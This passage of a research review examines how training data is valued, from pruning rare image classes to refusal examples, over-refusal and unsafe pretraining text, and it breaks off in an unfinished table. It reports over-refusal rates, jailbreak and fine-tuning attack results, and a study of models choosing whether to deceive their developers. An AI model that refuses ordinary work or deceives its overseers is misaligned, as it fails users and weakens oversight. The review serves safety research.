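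A's value is also hard to detect in average accuracy. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied by about 0.28 points between training runs, which is 28 times A's effect. Distinguishing that effect from noise would take roughly 6,000 runs with A and as many without it. A handful of runs would be enough to detect the effect on A's own test image.

A rare example's value also depends on how many other training examples could replace it. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which one training example of a kind is enough to get every test case of that kind right. Examples of the same kind get equal credit, as with the interchangeable refusal sets, so if a kind makes up a share ρ of the test cases and has m training examples, each example has a Shapley value of ρ/m. A kind with 1% of the test cases and 10 training examples gets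 0.001 per example, while one with 20% of the test cases and 2,000 training examples gets 0.0001. But if every kind makes up the same share of the training set as of the test set, all examples have the same value, however rare their kind is.

Faster methods of estimating influence can miss rare examples. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset, which was 720 times faster than full retraining. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect.

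### Pruning away whole classes

Dataset pruning discards part of a training set to save computation. Most methods train a preliminary model, score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores usually measure an example's difficulty or uncertainty rather than its contribution to test accuracy, but either kind of score determines which examples a model learns from.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods by average accuracy and by accuracy on the worst class. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, tends to keep images for which the predicted probability of the correct label fluctuates during training. With one standard network on CIFAR-100, it was arguably the best method on average accuracy. But when it kept only 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely.

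Dynamic Uncertainty removed the most images from the classes that were hardest for the full-data model. Rarity wasn't the cause, since every class started with 500 images. A plausible reason is that a model that never learns a class gives the correct label a steadily low probability, and the method counts a steady probability as low uncertainty.

### Two overlapping classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use two equally common classes of points on a line to show that keeping more of a difficult class isn't always enough to help it. The easy class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier picks a threshold and assigns everything above it to the hard class.

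The threshold with the lowest average error is about −0.17, where the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Moving it to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, which is the lowest possible error rate for the worse-off class. Minimising average error gives a threshold of −0.33 if the training set has twice as many hard points as easy ones, matching the ratio of the standard deviations.

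Suppose a pruning method deletes the most typical points, those within a fixed distance of their class's centre. It deletes more of the easy class, whose points are more tightly packed, so more hard points than easy ones remain. The best threshold is still −0.17, because the deleted points were far from the boundary and the points near it remain in their original proportions. Deleting points at random within each class until the ratio is two to one does move the threshold, because it also thins out the easy class near the boundary.

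### Quotas for each class

DRoP, the remedy that Vysogorets and colleagues propose, therefore sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within it. To keep a fraction d of the data, it keeps this fraction of class k:

d(k) = d × (1 − r(k)) / Z

Here r(k) is the preliminary model's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. If two classes are the same size, the model is 90% accurate on the first and 60% on the second, and half the data is to be kept, DRoP keeps 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the others.

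The table gives average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100. GraNd keeps the images with the largest gradients, and Forgetting keeps those that the model most often learns and then gets wrong again.

| Method | Half kept: average | Half kept: worst class | 30% kept: average | 30% kept: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8% | 30.1% | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% |
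| Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% | 56.1% | 26.3% |
| DRoP | 63.7% | 45.3% | 57.2% | 34.3% |

When trained on all the data, the model had an average accuracy of 70.0% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.8%. Discarding half of the images with DRoP raised worst-class accuracy by 9.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points.

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) changes the quotas during training. After each pass, it gives classes with a higher total loss a larger share of the next subset, and it picks high-loss images more often within each class. Hassan and colleagues tested it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose 13 groups range from 381 to 196,613 images. Using a tenth of the data in each pass, RCAP reached 68.5% accuracy on the worst group, close to the 69.7% from training on everything. Vysogorets and colleagues' method, which the paper calls MetriQ, reached 65.1%.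 Drawing a random tenth without replacement in each pass gave 0.7% on the worst group, though average accuracy across groups was 70.3%.

RCAP has an advantage over DRoP in this comparison because it can draw on the whole dataset throughout training. It saves computation, but it doesn't identify data a developer could avoid buying. The two groups' results conflict on ImageNet. Hassan and colleagues found 0% accuracy on the worst class after using MetriQ to discard half the images, while Vysogorets and colleagues had reported that MetriQ gave better worst-class accuracy than training on the full data. They used different models, and accuracy on the worst of 1,000 classes is a noisy measure.

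Like class-wise Shapley, both methods work only with labelled classes, so they don't protect a subpopulation within a class, such as the unusual bobsleds. Scoring whole images causes a related problem when an image contains many objects. *D3S2* (2026) reports that in street and indoor scenes, a single score per image averages away the signal from one rare object among twenty common ones.

### Scores that favour unusual examples

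Other scores rank rare data high. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced EL2N, which measures how wrong a model is about an example early in training:

EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of predicted class probabilities, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the average is over several training runs. Keeping the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved accuracy. Mild pruning of this kind can also help weak classes. When Vysogorets and colleagues kept the 80% of CIFAR-100 with the highest GraNd scores, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.0%.

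Heavier pruning reverses the benefit, as GraNd's 12.3% in the table shows. Paul and colleagues suspect that a training set of only the hardest examples leaves out whole subpopulations. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found that pruning made ImageNet's classes less balanced whether it removed the easy images or the hard ones. On a version of CIFAR-10 with some rare classes, *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that pruning the hardest images removed a disproportionate share of the rare classes' images.

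### Rare or mislabelled?

Pruning methods remove the hardest examples partly because many of them have wrong labels. Suppose a two-class model is 90% confident in the wrong answer for a correctly labelled photograph of something rare. The photograph's EL2N score is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27. An ordinary photograph with the wrong label gets the same score if the model is 90% confident in its true class. Memorization scores don't separate rare images from mislabelled ones either, and Feldman and Zhang's most memorized images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones. A refusal example could be mistaken for an error in the same way if most similar requests in the training data have helpful answers.

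Paul and colleagues found that dropping the very highest-scoring examples improved accuracy, especially when they added wrong labels, which gives developers a good reason to do it. But this kind of cleaning can also remove a lot of clean data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, mostly with wrong labels, and ran an automatic cleaner. At its most cautious setting, the cleaner caught 98% of the corrupted images, but two-thirds of what it removed was clean. In their analysis of such mistakes, the hardest fifth of clean images in each class made up 53% of the clean images removed. That share depends heavily on the definition of "hard": it was 18% for the hardest tenth and 81% for the hardest three-tenths. At 40% corruption, the hardest fifth made up only 0.1% of the clean images removed.

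How quickly a model forgets an example can help separate mislabeled examples from rare ones. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained a model on half of a dataset until it had learned every label, then continued training on the other half alone. The model quickly forgot the wrong labels, because the second half contained many similar images with correct labels. It forgot rare examples slowly, because little in the second half contradicted them.

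On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, ranking images by how quickly the model forgot them placed a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one about 94% of the time. A simpler score, the model's average confidence in the given label during initial training, did equally well. The two scores differed in which other images they flagged. Removing the images the model learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that many were rare and useful. Removing the images it forgot first improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and lowered it less than random removal when all labels were correct.

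The test's result depends on the length of the second round of training and on the learning rate. Maini and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, rare examples are also forgotten if the second round goes on long enough. With a very low learning rate, a large network may forget neither kind of example.

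## Refusal examples in chat model training

Developers build a chat model by training it to predict a large amount of text and then fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, a stage called post-training. Some also add safety data to the text used in the first stage, but refusal examples are mostly used in post-training. Post-training is short enough to run with and without a particular dataset, so benchmark gain is a practical way to value refusal examples. The measured value depends heavily on whether the benchmarks include a safety test.

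### Adding refusal examples

Meta ran a large experiment of this kind while developing its Llama 2 chat models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). It kept about 900,000 samples of helpfulness data fixed and trained six versions of the model, using 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. It then scored the responses with two reward models, which are trained to rate responses as a human judge would. One scored safety on risky prompts, and the other scored helpfulness on ordinary ones.

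Average safety scores rose sharply as the amount of safety data increased, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed flat, so a valuation based on helpfulness alone would have valued the 100,000 safety samples at about zero. Touvron and colleagues suspect that helpfulness stayed stable because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. Both reward models were Meta's own, so they may have the same gaps as the data they were used to evaluate.

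Over-refusal increased but remained rare on ordinary prompts. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that far fewer examples could change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned an earlier Meta model, LLaMA 7B, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to turn these questions into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals.

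When the model was trained without safety examples, 44 of 50 hand-checked responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. The average score on three ordinary question-answering benchmarks was 63.9% without safety examples and stayed between 63.6% and 63.9% however many were added. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts that contained alarming wording, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

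### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of chat models whose developers published all of their post-training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the full mix, then repeated the training without the safety datasets. They scored both versions on eleven ordinary benchmarks and on the average of six safety tests.

| Benchmark | Full mix | Without safety data | Change |
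|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 | −1.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.5 | +0.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
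| MATH (harder maths) | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 60.1 | 58.0 | −2.1 |

Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as generally "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it affects safety and little else. They also removed three other parts of the mix, one at a time: the maths data, WildChat (a collection of real conversations), and synthetic "persona" data for maths, coding and precise instructions. Readers can therefore compare each part's benchmark gain with and without the safety score in the average.

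| Data removed | Gain on all twelve scores | Gain on the eleven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Maths | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Persona | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| WildChat | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The safety data is the most valuable of the four when the average includes safety and the least valuable when it doesn't. The remaining gain of 0.6 is also doubtful. More than half of it comes from HumanEval and HumanEval+, two versions of the same coding test. The full-mix model was also the best of five runs that differed only in random seed, with averages from 59.8 to 60.1, so choosing it added about 0.2 to every gain in the middle column. The 18.4-point fall in safety is far too large for the choice of run to explain.

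The model without safety data still scored 74.7 on safety. One likely reason is that other parts of the mix contain responses from models that already refuse harmful requests, such as GPT-4o. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on people's shared ChatGPT conversations learn some of ChatGPT's refusals. The safety data's leave-one-out value doesn't include behaviour that the model can also learn from other data, as with the two interchangeable refusal sets earlier.

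### How the choice of benchmarks sets the value

The same refusal examples can have a value near zero, far below zero or well above it, depending on the benchmarks used. Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 safety examples lowered the average score on the three question-answering benchmarks by 0.2 points. A developer might add a fourth benchmark that measures the share of alarming but safe prompts the model answers properly. If the safety examples lowered that share from 100% to 50%, the average across the four benchmarks would fall by 12.6 points.

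Suppose the developer adds a fifth benchmark, the share of malicious instructions that the model handles safely. Without safety examples, that share would be about 12%, since 44 of 50 responses were unsafe. If the safety examples raise the share to 90%, the average change becomes +5.5 points.

An evaluation suite undervalues refusal data most when it tests for over-refusal but not for responses to harmful requests, because it then measures the drawback of refusal training but not the benefit. A suite that tests neither gives nearly the same value to careful refusal examples and to clumsy ones that make the model refuse to discuss harmless topics such as photography, so it can overvalue bad refusal data as well as undervalue good data.

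Including safety in the average can also change how whole models compare. Lambert and colleagues report averages with and without safety for several models of around 400 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek V3 scores higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B when safety is excluded (79.0 to 78.1) but lower when it is included (75.9 to 79.0). A developer who used the average without safety to decide which model's training methods to copy would pick DeepSeek V3, which scored 72.2 on safety, over Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86.8.

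### Over-refusal depends on the rest of the data

The amount of over-refusal that refusal examples cause depends on what else the model trains on. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to refuse the harmless parts of those requests. For example, a model trained to refuse a request that begins "Can you help me" and asks for a fake testimonial video may come to associate refusal with creating videos, or even with asking for help, as well as with deception.

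To test a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned small open models that had previously been modified to refuse very little. Each model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with normal answers. In one version, the harmless data was about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In another, it was only 248 requests, made by removing the harmful part of the harmful requests. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it.

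The table gives results for a model based on Llama 3. The first three rows show how often it refused harmless prompts, and the last two show attack success rates.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Refusals + general data | Refusals + matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K database prompts refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
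| Attack success, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

With the general data, the model refuses nearly all the maths problems, so the refusal examples would look very harmful even on a benchmark suite with no safety or over-refusal tests. With the matched data, they would have almost no effect on the maths score, but the model still over-refused many borderline prompts and gave slightly more harmful answers.

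This interaction makes credit difficult to assign. In a simplified version, the utility is the share of maths problems that the model answers. The model answers 100% before either dataset is added, 100% after adding only the matched data, 4% after adding only the refusal examples, and 99% after adding both.

Adding the refusal examples first lowers the utility by 96 points, and adding the matched data then raises it by 95. If the matched data is added first, the utility doesn't change, and the refusal examples then lower it by 1 point. The Shapley value is therefore −48.5 points for the refusal examples and +47.5 for the matched data. The leave-one-out value of the refusal examples is only −1, which better describes the harm they do in the final mix. If different suppliers provided the two sets, a Shapley payment based on this utility would charge the supplier of the refusal examples for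 damage that the other supplier's data had already prevented.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify some responses. The collapse in maths also doesn't always happen. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused no maths problems with either kind of harmless data. In Tülu 3, the safety data lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.7 points. Lambert and colleagues included contrastive prompts, which resemble requests the model should refuse but are safe to answer, and found that these helped to prevent over-refusal.

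### Costs in other languages

A developer who tests over-refusal only in English may also misjudge how much it reduces helpfulness. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four released chat models with copies edited to remove most of their tendency to refuse. They gave both versions safe prompts that look dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had GPT-5-mini judge which response was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the edited copy, so 50% means the two versions were equally helpful.

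| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 18% | 37% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 39% | +11 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 47% | −10 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of languages other than English consistently fare worse, but this is clearly true for only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's opposite result to weaker safety protection outside English, yet its rate of unsafe responses was nearly the same in English (6.7%) as in the other languages (about 7.0% on average).

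For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, every average in the table is below 50%, so the judge usually rated the original model as more helpful than the copy without refusals. This may be partly because the editing damaged the copies, as Gemma-3's copy scored nearly four points lower on general multilingual tests. The differences between languages are therefore better evidence than the averages themselves. Those differences shrank to 13 points for Gemma-3 and 8 for Qwen2.5 when Yoon and colleagues compared only responses of similar length.

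On ordinary prompts, the differences fell to about 6 points for Gemma-3 and zero for Qwen2.5. A standard benchmark suite translated into more languages would therefore miss most of this downside, as the English version does.

Yoon and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring what a dataset contributes. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 60,000 multilingual examples plus 20,000 English safety examples, and another on the same 60,000 plus 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples. On safe but dangerous-looking prompts, the judge preferred the version without safety data 58% of the time in English, but only 42% of the time on average in four other languages. English safety data therefore seemed to make the model less helpful mainly in English. However, the experiment covered only one model family, and a larger released model from that family had already shown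 the same pattern.

### Benchmarks used to judge data selection

Researchers need benchmarks to decide which method of selecting fine-tuning data is best. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) developed a method that selected 5% of 52,000 instruction-response pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this selection averaged a score of 47.7, compared with 42.2 when trained on the full set. They also tested four competing methods: Longest, DEITA, DS² and IFD.

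All of these scores are averages over the same eight benchmarks, which cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, misconceptions, reasoning, maths and chat quality. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Fu and colleagues say in an appendix that their method does not address security concerns, and they leave safety to future work. This is only one paper, and the Tülu 3 developers did consider safety when they chose their data. But a developer could adopt any of the five methods based on these results without learning how it affects refusals.

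Some of the methods might discard refusals for reasons unrelated to their quality. Longest keeps the longest responses, so one-line refusals would be among the first to go. IFD, on which Fu and colleagues based their own method, scores a response y to a request x as

IFD(x, y) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

where PPL, or perplexity, measures how hard it is for a small language model to predict the response. The method favours high scores but discards anything with a score of 1 or more, because the request hasn't made the response any easier to predict. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits thousands of different requests, so any one request may do little to predict it. Its score could then be close to 1, and a tiny difference would decide whether it ranked near the top or the method threw it out. Fu and colleagues did not report how many refusals each method kept, so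 it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

### Do refusal examples stop being useful?

A developer could agree that benchmarks should include safety but still argue that another refusal example is worth very little. Models seem to learn to refuse quickly. Bianchi and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 examples to greatly reduce harmful responses. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting written safe responses after a few thousand, because the model's own safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's. They switched to preference data, in which annotators compare several responses to a prompt, and to harder prompts.

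This argument is convincing for more examples of the same kind. Like the second of two interchangeable refusal sets, they add almost no safety and may add some over-refusal. The Tülu 3 experiment is consistent with this because it removed all the safety data, which measured the data's total value, not its marginal value.

However, a model can stop improving on one kind of request while it still has a lot to learn about another. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a step-by-step guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A developer who had collected only questions might see refusals level off on a test made of questions and wrongly conclude that refusal examples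 phrased as instructions would be worthless too.

The problem is likely to be worse for rare kinds of harm. Touvron and colleagues call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", because the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. Suppose one kind of harm makes up 1% of the prompts in a safety test, and 50 new examples raise the refusal rate on it from 20% to 90%. The safety score rises by 0.7 points. If safety is one of twelve scores, as in Tülu 3, the overall average rises by about 0.06 points. That is a fifth of the range Lambert and colleagues saw between random seeds, so the developer would probably conclude that the 50 examples had done nothing.

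Many safety tests are also so small that they probably contain no examples of rare harms. If a kind of harm accounts for one in 1,000 harmful requests, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none. Bianchi and colleagues' set of malicious instructions had 100 prompts. They tested only direct requests, not the disguised ones a determined attacker would use.

It is less clear whether refusals carry over to entirely new kinds of harm. The closest evidence is another test by Bianchi and colleagues, which asked models for dangerous advice about physical safety, such as explaining why drivers should push a potato into their car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. These requests are quite unlike asking for help with a burglary, yet models trained on more safety examples complied with them less often. But Bianchi and colleagues measured this by counting responses that began with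 "No" or "I am sorry". The same models also became more likely to refuse safe prompts, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater tendency to refuse anything unusual.

Tülu 3 doesn't settle the question either. Lambert and colleagues set aside benchmarks for every skill except safety and did not look at them during development, so that they could later check whether their choices worked beyond the tests that had guided them.

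A better test would leave one kind of harm out of the training data and measure how often the model refuses requests for it as the number of other refusal examples grows. Researchers would then add a few dozen examples of the missing kind and check whether the model also refuses similar but harmless prompts. If the added examples made little difference, developers would have good reason to pay almost nothing for more refusal data, even for harms they had not yet covered. If they made a large difference, a single price for all refusal examples would be too low for the new kinds and probably too high for the rest.

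## Unsafe text in pretraining corpora

Before pretraining, the first stage of a chat model's training, developers commonly filter out text they consider unsafe. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed "not safe for work" content from a recent model's corpus.

A filter that removes unsafe text from a pretraining corpus in effect gives that text a value of zero or less. But some of the text may be safety-relevant, because a model that has never seen hateful or fraudulent text may be worse at recognising requests for it. Experiments have found that removing unsafe text can make a model either more or less safe.

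### Scoring text from 0 to 5

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) rates how unsafe web text is on a scale from 0 to 5. Text suitable for any audience scores 0, and mild swearing scores 1. Minor insults or medical advice without a disclaimer score 2, and prejudiced remarks or moderate violence score 3. Slurs and detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and threats and instructions for crimes score 5. Two classifiers scored each text, and the researchers used the higher score to reduce the amount of unsafe text they missed, so some harmless text also scored above 0.

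They then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. Every model went through the same kind of fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and then training on GSM8K maths problems. Harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers measured attack success rates afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average of nine ordinary benchmarks |
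|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rephrased unsafe text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Keeping only the safest text raised the attack success rate by 5 percentage points. The benchmark average hardly changed, so a valuation based on benchmark gain would have valued the removed text at near zero, despite its effect on safety.

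Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The filter removed everything from mild swearing to violent threats, so it is unclear which of these the model needed.

### Rewriting unsafe text

A language model produced the rephrased data by turning text scored 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, it turned a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding this data to the safest text lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points. The filter had removed text on these same subjects, so their framing seems to matter a great deal.

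The researchers turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. These refusals lowered the rate by another 8.5 points. They then turned the dialogues into articles about the ethical principles involved, which they call moral education, and the rate fell by a further 5.1 points.

Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but its gain was the smallest of the three steps. This doesn't make it the least valuable dataset, because each gain is a marginal contribution in one fixed order, and moral education was added last, after the refusals from which it was made. Calculating Shapley values for the three datasets would require models trained on all eight combinations, but the experiment covers only four.

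In another version, the researchers inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages. When the finished model generated text, their search method discarded the continuations most likely to lead to that marker. This lowered the attack success rate to 8.4%.

### Toxic text that helped later training

A more direct test is to add unsafe text without rewriting it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

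The methods tested included ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Change |
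|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |

The 4chan text appears to have been very useful when the models are tested after DPO, but a developer who tested them right after pretraining would conclude that it had done harm.

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so later training can suppress it with less damage to everything else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of a model trained without it. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but the model trained with 4chan text had more parts where detection was especially accurate, and steering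 uses those parts.

Too much 4chan text reduced the benefit. After DPO, toxicity was 26.9 with 15% 4chan text and 29.3 with 20%. Without steering, 4chan text also didn't make the model more resistant to an attack that searches for adversarial prompts. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the model with 10% 4chan text and 80% of the time against the clean one. Strong steering reduced these rates to 38.5% and 46%, but made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

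### Hazardous biology text

For dangerous technical knowledge, the evidence favours filtering. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the corpus. In the last part of training, they used a more selective filter that ran those documents through a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

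The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous to publish. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored about 44% and a filtered one about 34%; guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%. The filtered model did slightly better on three other ordinary benchmarks.

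They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled one of those safeguards.

Removing unsafe text from the pretraining data did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a prompt. An attacker might also train for longer, though collecting good data for this could be expensive.

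Even so, this biology text had a negative value for safety, since removing it made models safer. Removing it lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly, so a valuation based on those benchmarks would put its value near zero. The same valuation would also put the unsafe text in *Safety Pretraining* near zero, although removing that text made models less safe.

### Knowledge and tendencies

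O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and those facts appear in a small share of documents, so filtering can withhold them. A model can be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request without such facts, and it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The one pretrained on filtered text was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful responses, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful compliance. These results support the distinction, although the models were small. They also suggest that the 5-point increase from filtering in *Safety Pretraining* depends on the test.

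Filtering can also change a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between good and bad behaviour in situations an AI system might face, such as whether to deceive its developers. Straight after pretraining, a model chose the bad option 45% of the time if its corpus was unfiltered and 31% if the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the unfiltered corpus reduced the rate to 9%.

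Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate at which the model chose the bad option to 51%. But after all the models received the same further training, this model chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model. This resembles the reversal with 4chan text, though the evidence is weaker. The added text made no difference before the further training on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, and both models chose the bad option 40% of the time.

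Knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses is harder to handle, because removing it also denies it to honest users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still favours filtering as long as later safeguards remain weak, and reports that a developer could train the removed content back into a model fairly efficiently. The same text could then be harmful in the training data of a public model but valuable in that of a version for trusted biologists.

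### Safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues training on text, usually chosen to improve particular abilities. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this stage to teach models to reason about harmful and ordinary requests together.

The researchers started with about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. It then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. For unsafe prompts, the answer was a refusal or a safe alternative. After another model checked the results, about 200 million tokens of training text remained.

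The researchers applied this to Qwen3 models of three sizes and then fine-tuned them on about 10,000 examples, of which either half or none concerned safety. They also tested models trained on about 2.7 billion tokens of the *Safety Pretraining* data before fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No added stage | *Safety Pretraining* data | Safety mid-training |
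|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, half safety | 17.2% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| 1.7B, general only | 26.3% | 37.1% | 11.2% |
| 4B, half safety | 10.8% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 4B, general only | 13.6% | 17.3% | 7.6% |
| 8B, half safety | 12.6% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 8B, general only | 11.6% | 15.9% | 5.1% |

Safety mid-training gave the lowest rate in every row. The *Safety Pretraining* data helped at all three sizes when fine-tuning included safety examples, but seemed to do harm at all three when it didn't.

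This second reversal is less certain than it looks, because the models in different columns were fine-tuned on answers written by different models. Models given the *Safety Pretraining* data were safer in both cases than those fine-tuned on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, though by only 0.2 points for the smallest model with general-only fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also added the data to models that had already finished pretraining, whereas Maini and colleagues used it from the start.

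Safety mid-training also appeared to greatly improve general ability. Before fine-tuning, the 4B model's average score on ordinary benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Much of the gain probably came from chat-format answers to general questions in the mid-training data, which would help any model that hadn't yet been fine-tuned. It is fairer to compare the model with and without safety mid-training after fine-tuning both versions on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

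| Model | Attack success, without → with mid-training | General ability, without → with mid-training |
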